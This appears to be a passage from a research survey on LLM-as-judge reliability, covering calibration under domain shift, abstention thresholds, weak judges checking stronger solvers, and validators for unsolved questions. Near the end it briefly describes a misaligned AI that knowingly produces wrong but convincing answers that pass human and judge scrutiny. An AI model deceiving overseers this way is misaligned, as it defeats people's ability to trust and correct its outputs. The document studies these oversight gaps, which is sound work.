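Afrin and Shihab use an example to show that a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a judge will stay calibrated in a new domain. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers at 25% and half at 75%. In the first domain, a quarter of the low-scoring answers and three quarters of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In the second domain, these rates are swapped. Half of all answers are correct in both domains and the distribution of scores is the same, but every score in the second domain is off by 50 percentage points. Unlabelled items can't reveal this error because the domains differ only in their labels.

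A large gap can prove that a correction has failed. Calibration error, averaged over all answers, is always at least as large as the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers:

calibration error ≥ |share correct − average score|

Suppose a correction gives an average score of 70% in a domain where 70% of answers are correct. In a new domain, only 40% are correct but the average score falls only to 65%, so the calibration error is at least 25 points. Comparing the average score with accuracy can show that a correction has failed, but it can't show that one works, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out in the average.

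The test also needs far too many labels. With 16 from each domain, it never rejected anything after allowing for chance. In simulations with 1,024 from each domain, it caught only 13% of the failures. The gap was also a poor warning sign, since its correlation with how much Platt scaling helped or hurt was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 when the second model wrote the answers. Measuring the gap requires labels from the new domain, and the developer would do better to use those labels to fit the correction.

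### New answers to the same kind of question

A judge can face a shift even when the questions come from the same source, because the systems it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this with olympiad-style maths problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three models as judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers written by the same model. They then tested the judges on unseen problems, with answers from both the older models and newer ones that solved 42–50%.

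Every judge trained on older models' answers was less accurate on newer models' answers, under all three training methods. Judges trained on the newer answers were, with one exception, less accurate on the older ones. Judges therefore appear to do best on the kind of answer they were trained on, rather than simply finding better models' mistakes harder to spot. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy on the older ones.

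Singh and colleagues measured accuracy but not abstention, so their results don't show whether the judges' confidence would have fallen with their accuracy. If confidence didn't fall, more mistakes would pass the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold for the newer answers can prevent this, but it may reduce coverage, as it did for Badshah and colleagues' judge with web search.

### Repairs that need no new labels

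Reweighting gives a calibration item more weight if items like it are more common in the new domain. It needs unlabelled items from that domain, and it assumes that items that look the same are equally likely to be labelled "correct" in both domains and that the calibration set includes some of every kind. In a simulation that met both assumptions, Afrin and Shihab's version cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with the ideal weights. On the real domains, the score was 0.362 with or without reweighting. A simple classifier could almost always tell the two domains' questions apart, which suggests that the calibration set contained hardly any items like the new ones. Reweighting cannot correct for that, for example when the calibration items are maths problems and the new ones are summaries.

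A developer can also monitor the judge for signs that its inputs have changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms for such changes on two small Qwen models that, like the decision model JEV, return a probability for each listed option. Each test stream began with 200 familiar items and then switched to a new source. The best alarms detected a change of domain in at least 97% of streams, usually within about a dozen items.

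Alarms based on confidence or on the content of the inputs almost never went off when only the mix of correct labels changed. A test that compared the model's rate of choosing each label with its usual rate detected 95–99% of these changes, but it also raised false alarms in 6–10% of unchanged streams. For a judge that marks single answers, such a change would occur when a better model starts writing them. The alarm alone couldn't show whether the answers had improved or the judge had begun to miss errors.

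Detecting a shift is not enough to determine the new threshold. When Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm, the share of general-knowledge question streams that exceeded a 10% error target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. It would be safer to escalate every item after an alarm until someone has labelled enough of them to set a new threshold.

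A better measure of confidence helped more consistently. The researchers took thresholds chosen on familiar tasks and tested them three times in each of nine new settings. The table shows how many tests had an error rate above 10%.

| Confidence measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned from several features of the probabilities | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

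The learned measure also uses the top option's lead over the second and the number of options. A top probability of 60% surely means something different with two options than with 77. Even with this measure, some tasks had no useful threshold, like the new subject in the opening example. When the smaller model sorted customer messages or financial news into many categories, even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time.

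Agreement between a model's own answers can also replace labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each calibration question twice and train a predictor to estimate, from the first answer, whether the second will match. On new languages and question sets, the predictor's ECE averaged 0.110, compared with 0.175 for the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which only adjusts the token probabilities, made calibration worse than no adjustment when it was moved between two sets of maths problems. A developer could repeat the procedure on the new items, since it needs no correct answers. But Zollo and colleagues point out that the predictor may inherit the error when a model is consistently wrong. For example, if a judge always expects an outdated function call, its two answers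 would match even though both are wrong.

### What fresh labels can fix

Labels from the new items are the most dependable remedy, and a few hundred may be enough. Salem and colleagues took a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B from a harder ten-option exam and applied it to the science questions. It was so strict that the model answered only 29% of them. They then chose new thresholds from labelled science questions:

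| Labelled questions from the new set | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

With 25 labels the model could answer nothing, because certifying an error rate under 10% takes at least 29 accepted answers without a mistake.

Retraining a judge and resetting its threshold with labels from a new task doesn't always make it usable there. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on 300 labelled items from a new task and used another 160 to choose a threshold. For sorting customer requests, the larger model then answered 67% of items and got 3.5% of those answers wrong. For financial news, it answered 7% and got 27% of those wrong, though that is only about 6 errors in 22 answers. It declined all of a bank's customer messages, which were still too difficult for it.

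Sometimes the target itself is out of reach without heavy abstention. If a judge would be wrong on a share μ of all items and the target is α, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* shows that the judge must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. With μ = 40% and α = 10%, the minimum is a third. Even a judge that declined only its wrong verdicts would have to drop about 33 of its 40 errors per 100 items, leaving about 7 errors in 67 verdicts. A real judge also declines some correct verdicts, so it has to abstain more. Estimating μ on a sample of new items therefore shows whether the target is worth pursuing.

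The same paper took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering trivia. Models had error rates of 40–84% on the new data. A fixed threshold exceeded the 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers. A threshold that was adjusted after every answer also exceeded the target, at all seven adjustment speeds tried. A monitor that allowed answers only while the accumulated evidence supported them stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, but it required the right answer to every item, including those it declined. The paper proves that a method that gets feedback only on the items it answers can't guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts unless it declines every item.

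When a judge escalates the items it declines, people supply verdicts on them, but nobody checks the items it accepts unless the developer has a sample of those labelled too.

Such labels are easy to get for code with reliable tests or maths problems with known answers, but to label a long proof or a piece of specialist advice, someone has to do the judging that the LLM was meant to replace.

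## Judging answers the judge could not produce

Handing that work to an LLM judge makes sense if checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. This is clearly true of some mathematical problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. If most tasks were like this, a judge could oversee a system well beyond its own ability. The opposing view is that a judge can't grade solutions to a problem it can't solve, because it can't tell a correct solution from one that only looks correct.

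Tests from 2024 supported the opposing view. White and colleagues built LiveBench, a benchmark that scores answers against objectively correct ones, partly because they had found GPT-4 Turbo unreliable as a judge of hard maths and logic. Son and colleagues tested judges on KUDGE, a Korean collection, and found that even the best struggled with prompts that needed complex reasoning, in both English and Korean. On JudgeBench, models that solved more of the problems were also better at choosing between answers to them. The best models are now far ahead of the judges in these tests, but the models whose answers need judging have improved as well.

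### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The case for the first view is strongest for simple facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the old facts sooner than the ability to confirm them.

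Commercial models show the same gap on real facts that few people write about. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score half of the time. When asked about a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks both claims separately. If its two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

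| Model accepts | Calculation | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only the wrong score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

A judge that can recall the facts only half of the time would still be useful if it abstained whenever it accepted both scores or neither. It would settle 73% of disputes and get about 3% of those wrong.

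The result depends on how plausible the wrong claim is. Davidson and colleagues also asked which song had held a given position in a weekly music chart. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. In the training experiment, when the researchers updated a fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers. A judge whose training data includes a software update might therefore still approve an outdated function call.

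GPT-5.4 Nano, one of the smaller models, sensibly refused to answer most questions about poorly covered facts, since it hardly ever knew the answer. But it didn't decline when Davidson and colleagues asked it to verify answers to the same kinds of question. Training a model to say "I don't know" when answering evidently doesn't ensure that it will abstain when judging.

### Checking a proof step by step

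A long proof rarely has a check as simple as one multiplication. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Human annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as correct only if it was right, properly justified and didn't depend on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

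The three models then judged their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as some reason for optimism that a judge can be less capable than the system it checks.

That comparison sets a low bar, though. A judge that calls every step correct is right about exactly as many steps as the solver got right, so it only has to catch a few errors to come out ahead. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps the judge accepts, and c the share of wrong steps it catches. Then

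share judged correctly = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Across all the solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of correct steps (a = 0.97) and caught about 44% of mistakes (c = 0.44). If half of the steps were correct, it would judge about 70% of all steps correctly. That score would make it seem much better at checking than at solving, even though it misses more than half of the mistakes.

The two rates are more informative separately. The table shows both, calculated from the published scores, and the last column applies them to the benchmark's 1,080 correct and 780 wrong steps.

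| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Share of accepted steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 40% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 42% |

GPT-5 was the best judge, averaging 86.5% across the two rates. The weak judges failed by approving nearly everything, so GPT-4.1's approval was almost no evidence that a step was right. In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a mid-sized open judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

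Judges that were better at solving hard maths problems generally ranked higher, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for checking, which is close to the second view. More reasoning also helped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 with low reasoning effort and 75 with high, on a scale that penalises a judge for being good at only one of the two tasks. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, probably because the quick verdicts kept missing the same errors.

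### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

All three models that judged one another's solutions caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger solvers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with 15 models. Each model answered questions in maths, general knowledge and ordinary-language reasoning, and judged the answers of all the others.

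Judges caught a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so easier problems don't explain the difference. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. When a stronger model missed a case early on, the rest of its solution tended to be consistent with the mistake, so it showed no obvious errors.

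A drop like this makes the judge's approvals much less reliable. Suppose both models get half of their answers right and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers from the weaker model, the judge accepts 45 correct and 16 wrong, so 26% of its approvals are mistaken. Out of 100 from the stronger model, it accepts 45 correct and about 42 wrong, so 48% are mistaken. A developer who had tested the judge only on the weaker model's answers would not expect the higher error rate.

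Judges rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, while their rate of catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. Many judges solved the problem themselves, then compared their solution with the answer they were judging. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. A judge that works this way is limited by its ability to solve the problem, even though it was asked only to judge an answer.

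### A verifier that approves what it cannot question

A judge might do better if it could ask questions. In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof lets a limited verifier check the claims of a much more powerful prover by challenging it. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) applies this idea to language models, without the mathematical guarantees.

The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier sees these and the prover's written explanation, then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the least convincing claim. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim and may change its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier hasn't accepted or rejected the answer after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted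 it and the prover never changed it. It can withhold or escalate the others.

This worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of the answers survived unchanged. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. With GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, only 43% survived, but 97.6% of those were right.

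A simpler method was just as good on this test. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only the unanimous answers covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This took eight calls per question, while the dialogue took about three. The two methods missed partly different errors. Sedoc and colleagues found that 54% of the questions had answers that were unanimous and also passed a stricter verifier, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

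They then moved to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields.

| Prover | Verifier | Answers that survived | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |

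For the strongest pair, answers that survived the challenges were more likely to be correct, although 41% of them were still wrong. For Sonnet and Haiku, surviving answers were slightly less likely to be correct, even though survival had been associated with a 32-point gain in accuracy for the same pair on GPQA. A verifier's record on hard questions can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on harder ones.

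Sedoc and colleagues' explanation is that Haiku could challenge an answer only when it knew something about the subject. When it knew nothing, it had no objection to raise and accepted. An invented example shows how this can produce a negative difference even when the verifier is good at judging familiar questions. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are on familiar subjects and 40 are not:

| Type of question | Verdict | Answers | Right |
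|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Accepted | 9 | 6 |
| Familiar | Rejected | 51 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar | Accepted | 40 | 4 |

On familiar subjects, the verifier accepts nine answers, of which six are right, compared with 24% of the answers it rejects. But it also accepts every answer on unfamiliar subjects, where the questions are harder for the prover too. Altogether it accepts 49 answers, of which 10 (20%) are right, so accepted answers are right less often than rejected ones. If it had declined to judge the unfamiliar questions, it would have accepted only the nine answers on familiar subjects.

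The system treats the absence of an objection as approval, which is the reverse of abstention. It would release the answers that the verifier understood least and send those it understood slightly better to a stronger model or a person for review. The verifier's options encourage this, because it can accept, reject or challenge an answer but has no option for a question beyond its ability. When the researchers had one model both answer and verify in a single response, it always accepted its own answer unless the prompt required at least one challenge.

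The explanation is plausible, but the prover and the verifier both changed from one pair to the next, so the results can't show how much was due to the verifier alone. The negative difference of 7.1 points would also be only about two standard errors, even over the 513 questions that the strongest pair answered. It is safer to conclude that Haiku's approval was uninformative on this exam than that it was reliably misleading.

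Competence also varies by subject. The strongest pair's difference was 49 points in maths but −24 in engineering, though the engineering figure comes from only 25 questions and could easily be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a shrinking difference can warn operators that the verifier is out of its depth. Operators would need labelled questions of similar difficulty to calculate it, because it depends on which answers were right. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that the warning needs no answer key.

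A designer could add a "cannot assess" verdict and count it as a refusal to approve. Models may use such an option too rarely, as they did with "none of the above" in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Sedoc and colleagues also told the verifier to challenge by default, including whenever a claim relied on facts it couldn't verify. On GPQA, this raised the accuracy of Sonnet's surviving answers from 84.2% to 89.9% but lowered coverage from 77% to 65%.

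### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer can spare the judge from solving the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's high overall agreement with human annotators can hide poor performance on the questions it couldn't answer itself. They addressed this by showing the judge a correct answer written by a person. When given good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

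People still have to supply those references, and they have limits too. The annotators for *No Free Labels* could label an answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". One answer about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio received one "incorrect" and two "not sure" labels.

A reference answer works best when a question has only one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items they flag and the share of good items they leave alone, where 0.5 is chance. In an exploratory test on factual questions with one correct answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference. But with the reference, the judge also caught 88% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the 85% it caught with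 the background text containing the facts.

On news summaries, the judge did worse when it was given a reference. Its task was to find sentences that misreported the article, and the reference was a correct summary of the same article.

| What the judge sees besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
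| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Two good summaries can include different details, but the judge seems to have flagged sentences because the reference didn't mention them, even when it could have confirmed them from the article. The result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, but Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with new verdicts and got nearly the same figures.

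Their study also shows that some errors can't be detected from the answer alone, however skilled the judge. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed out that one source gave a price range. Across 1,100 claims from other datasets, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A judge without the document should have abstained on most of these claims.

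Judges without the article erred in the opposite direction from Haiku and flagged most of the correct sentences. The difference probably comes from the task. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of defect types, asked it to report any it found, and on the summaries counted a defect if the judge raised it in any of three attempts. A judge that is out of its depth may therefore approve or flag by default, depending on how the developer frames the question. Flagging by default is safer, but it sends so many good answers to a human that the judge saves little work.

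### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge given a reference answer can still rely on its own belief. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. Each reference came with one answer that matched it and one that didn't, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The table shows results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

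| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, unrelated wrong reference | Points lost with a plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. The loss almost disappeared when the substitute reference was an answer the judge believed, so the judges understood the task. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step made it worse with unrelated references, increasing its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

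Lee and colleagues write that all the judges were substantially less accurate with swapped references, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the weakness is not common to all judges. Some overrides may also not have been faults, because the swapped references were false. A judge that rejects an absurd reference disobeys its instructions but may protect the developer from a labelling error.

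A judge whose knowledge is out of date may override a correct reference. Lee and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since judges followed swapped references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where they probably had weaker beliefs. A reference should therefore help most when the judge has no firm belief. It may not correct a judge that is confidently wrong, and an abstention threshold misses that case too.

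### Where each position holds

Whether a judge needs to be able to solve a problem depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solving ability, with correlations above 0.9. On hard problems, extra ability made little difference. Judging accuracy levelled off at around 65% in maths and didn't improve at all in the other two areas. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B for filtering answers to the hardest problems, and neither helped much. These were mostly models from 2024, so the threshold for a "hard" problem has certainly moved since then.

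A judge can assess answers it could not produce when it has a decisive check that is simpler than the original task, such as multiplying two factors, running reliable tests or comparing a reply with the one correct answer. It can also do this when it recognises a fact it couldn't recall, or when the wrong answers contain obvious mistakes. Its own problem-solving ability limits its judging when it has to reconstruct the argument to find the error, or lacks the knowledge to ask a useful question. Long proofs can present either situation, since a contradiction between two lines is easy to spot, but a missing case may be noticeable only to someone who could have written the proof.

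The kind of oversight described in Google DeepMind's plan often falls under the second view, because a weaker judge checks a stronger system whose mistakes are consistent and well argued. The gap in Hard2Verify doesn't settle whether such oversight works, because each model there was checking its own solutions. A better test would give the strongest available system hard problems with known answers, keep only its wrong solutions, and count how many the judge approves. If the judge approves most of them, its approval is little evidence that a solution to such a problem is correct, however well the judge does on average. The test can include only problems that somebody has already solved.

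## Verdicts on questions nobody has solved

People would most like language models to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, but a judge has nothing to compare those answers with. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from 500 unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They had language models answer the questions and used other models to decide which answers deserved an expert's attention.

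Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions. They used simple rules to keep those that were at least two years old and had views and votes but no answers, which left 33,916. One language model attempted each question, and another estimated whether the question was clearly stated, whether the attempt was right and whether an expert could do better. Human reviewers chose the final 500 from the 7,685 that passed. Over 300 come from two mathematics sites. Others range from physics to science fiction, where a user may remember part of a plot and want the title of the book. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved because they received little attention, not because they are hard.

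### A judge built to reject

Nie and colleagues call their judges validators because they are meant to rule out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. The standard validator uses OpenAI's o3 model and makes three checks. It first works out what question the answer would fit and compares that with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any run fails.

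Testing a validator requires answers that are known to be right or wrong, so the researchers used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in place of unsolved ones. Five models answered 100 questions each and got 65 right in total. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and some rows are missing a few answers.

| Validator | Right answers approved (of 65) | Wrong answers approved (of 435) | Share of approvals that were right |
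|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 65 | 435 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 59 | 386 | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 51 | 195 | 21% |
| o3, each check made three times | 22 | 49 | 31% |
| o3, each check made five times | 16 | 45 | 26% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each check made three times | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The answers Claude approved were right no more often than answers in general. The best validator approved an answer only if both o3 and Gemini passed it on every check. Of the answers it approved, 40% were right (its precision), and it approved 25% of all the right answers (its recall). Because it approved only 40 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is wide, from about 25% to 57%.

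This validator made the correct decision on 85.4% of answers, slightly worse than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting everything. It could still save experts a lot of reading, because two in five of the 40 answers it approved were right, compared with about one in eight of all 500. But an expert who read only the approved answers would miss 49 of the 65 right ones.

Stricter checking did not reliably help. When o3 ran each check five times instead of three, it approved six fewer right answers but only four fewer wrong ones, so precision fell. These validators return only a pass or a fail, so developers have no confidence threshold to raise, and requiring more unanimous votes is a poor substitute. If o3 can't detect the mistake in an answer, it will probably miss it on the fifth reading too. Each extra reading also adds another chance that o3 will reject a right answer it has trouble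 verifying.

Nie and colleagues were encouraged that models' ability to validate answers seemed to grow faster than their ability to produce them. For example, o3 correctly answered about 20% of the exam questions but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. Most of those answers were wrong, though, so a validator that rejected all of them would almost certainly have scored higher.

### Ten right answers

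The researchers then ran the standard o3 validator on eight models' answers to the unsolved questions. At least one answer passed for 144 of the 500 questions. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer for 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator did not detect.

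Ten of the 91 checked answers were right, or 11%, well below the 31% precision in the trial. The checked answers were not a fair sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. With the 53 unchecked answers included, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them are right, to 44%, if all of them are.

People mainly reviewed answers that the validator had passed, so it isn't clear how many right answers it rejected. In the trial it rejected about two thirds of the right answers. Nie and colleagues did have people review every answer from four models to 25 of the unsolved questions. The reviewers and the validator agreed completely on three of the models, but only because both rejected all 75 answers, so their agreement shows very little about whether a validator can recognise a right answer. For the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator approved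 three answers and the reviewers accepted one.

The project's results page, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, adds two models that were not in the original study, GPT-5 and K2-Think, but the number of solved questions is still 10. The validator approved GPT-5's answers to 88 questions, more than for any other model, but none of them counts as verified by a person. They may still be correct, since the page doesn't give the number that anyone has checked. UQ's page for DeepSeek R1 labels one approved answer, about the physics of a gas, "Needs Human Verification". The validator can evidently approve answers faster than volunteers can check them.

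### Why most approvals can be wrong

If right answers are rare enough, most of the answers a fairly accurate judge approves will be wrong. Suppose 1% of answers are right, and a judge classifies both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 9 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, or eleven wrong answers for each right one. The table shows the same judge with different shares of right answers, per 10,000 answers.

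| Share of answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 13% | 1,170 | 870 | 57% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that an approved answer is right = odds before judging × (share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved)

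In this example, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 99 before judging. The judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9, so the odds that an approved answer is right are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. For half of the approvals to be right, the ratio would have to be 99, so a judge that approved 90% of right answers could approve only 0.9% of wrong ones.

In the trial, the o3 validator approved 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 3. If it behaved the same way on the unsolved questions, about 4% of the answers to them would have to be right to produce 10 right answers among 91 approved. The drop in precision from 31% to 11% may therefore reflect only a smaller share of right answers, rather than a validator that got worse on unsolved questions. Nobody can confirm this without knowing how many of the answers were right.

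Several checks would solve the problem if their mistakes were independent, because their ratios would multiply. Three independent checks, each with a ratio of 9, would have a combined ratio of 729, and 88% of approvals would be right even if only 1% of answers were. But o3 made nine judgments of each approved answer, and its ratio was only 3.

The arithmetic also affects the guarantees developers can give. The 90% judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, so it meets a 10% error target without abstaining, even though 92% of its approvals are wrong. A developer would have to certify the approvals separately. To show that fewer than 10% of them are wrong, the developer would need at least 29 approved answers, all of them correct, but UQ's results page lists only ten solved questions.

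### When people would approve a wrong answer

The validators discussed so far judge whether an answer is correct, whereas an approval judge predicts what a person would say about it. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that produces confident answers which survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. An approval judge that saw such an answer might correctly predict that people would approve it. Its verdict would be right by the label it was trained on, so it would have no reason to abstain. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the paid testers let 86% of the commands through, and a judge that predicted those testers perfectly would have done the same.

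The difficulty is that "I cannot tell what the human would say" and "the human could not tell" are separate problems. A judge has the first problem when it can't predict a person's verdict. The human could not tell if people approve right and wrong answers to that kind of question about equally often. Some invented approval rates show how the two can come apart:

| Kind of answer | People approve it if right | People approve it if wrong | Can the judge predict what people will say? | Is approval evidence that it is right? |
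|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 99% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Long, persuasive proof | 95% | 95% | Yes | No |
| Proof in strange notation | 5% | 5% | Yes | No |
| Topic on which reviewers guess | 50% | 50% | No | No |

People's verdicts are uninformative for everything except the sum, but a well-calibrated approval judge would abstain only on the topic where reviewers guess.

Abstention methods that learn from human preferences measure whether the judge can predict the human's verdict. Examples are simulated annotators, ensembles of reward models and measures of how far an item lies from the training data. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* likewise covers only agreement with the human majority. Disagreement between people can suggest that they could not judge the item, but people who are all fooled by the same argument will agree.

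P(True), probes trained on correctness and judges that search the web assess whether the answer is right, rather than whether the human could tell. That is closer to what is needed for unsolved questions, but developers need correct labels to train these methods, set their thresholds or check whether they work.

*Position* (2026) argues that every method for estimating a model's uncertainty lacks an external standard, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be. That seems too strong for questions with known answers, where researchers can count how often verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. The objection does hold for unsolved questions, because nobody can yet check which verdicts are right.

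A developer could use problems with known solutions to measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers would see a mixture of both without the key, and the developer would compare how often they approved each. If the two rates were similar for some kind of problem, the approval judge should abstain on that kind, however predictable the reviewers were. Letting reviewers say that they can't tell, and training the judge to predict that response, would also help. Reviewers on UQ's website already rate both the answer's correctness and their own confidence, but their ratings can capture only doubts they are aware of. People may also be easier to fool on unsolved problems than on solved ones.

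KWIK learning, which requires a learner to predict accurately or say "I don't know", can't help without labels either. The learner can eliminate candidate rules only because it gets a label after each "I don't know". Without those labels, it can't eliminate any and has to decline every similar question.

Using human approval in place of the missing label would be dangerous. KWIK learning can handle noisy labels whose errors average out, but if people consistently approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the learner could discard the true rule and keep one that describes what people find convincing.

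### Testing an answer on related problems

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test a solution by whether it helps a model solve related problems with known answers, rather than by asking the model whether the solution is right. They put the solution in the prompt, let the model attempt the related problems many times, and score the solution by the share of attempts that succeed. A solution with a sound method should help more than one with a flawed method.

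In one example, a research problem about the mathematical structure D8 reduces to counting certain objects, and the correct count is 11,504. A wrong solution made the same reduction but counted something else and got 170. One of the related problems asks for the corresponding count for another structure, E7. A model that copied the wrong method would presumably fail there, and the failure would be visible because the answer is known.

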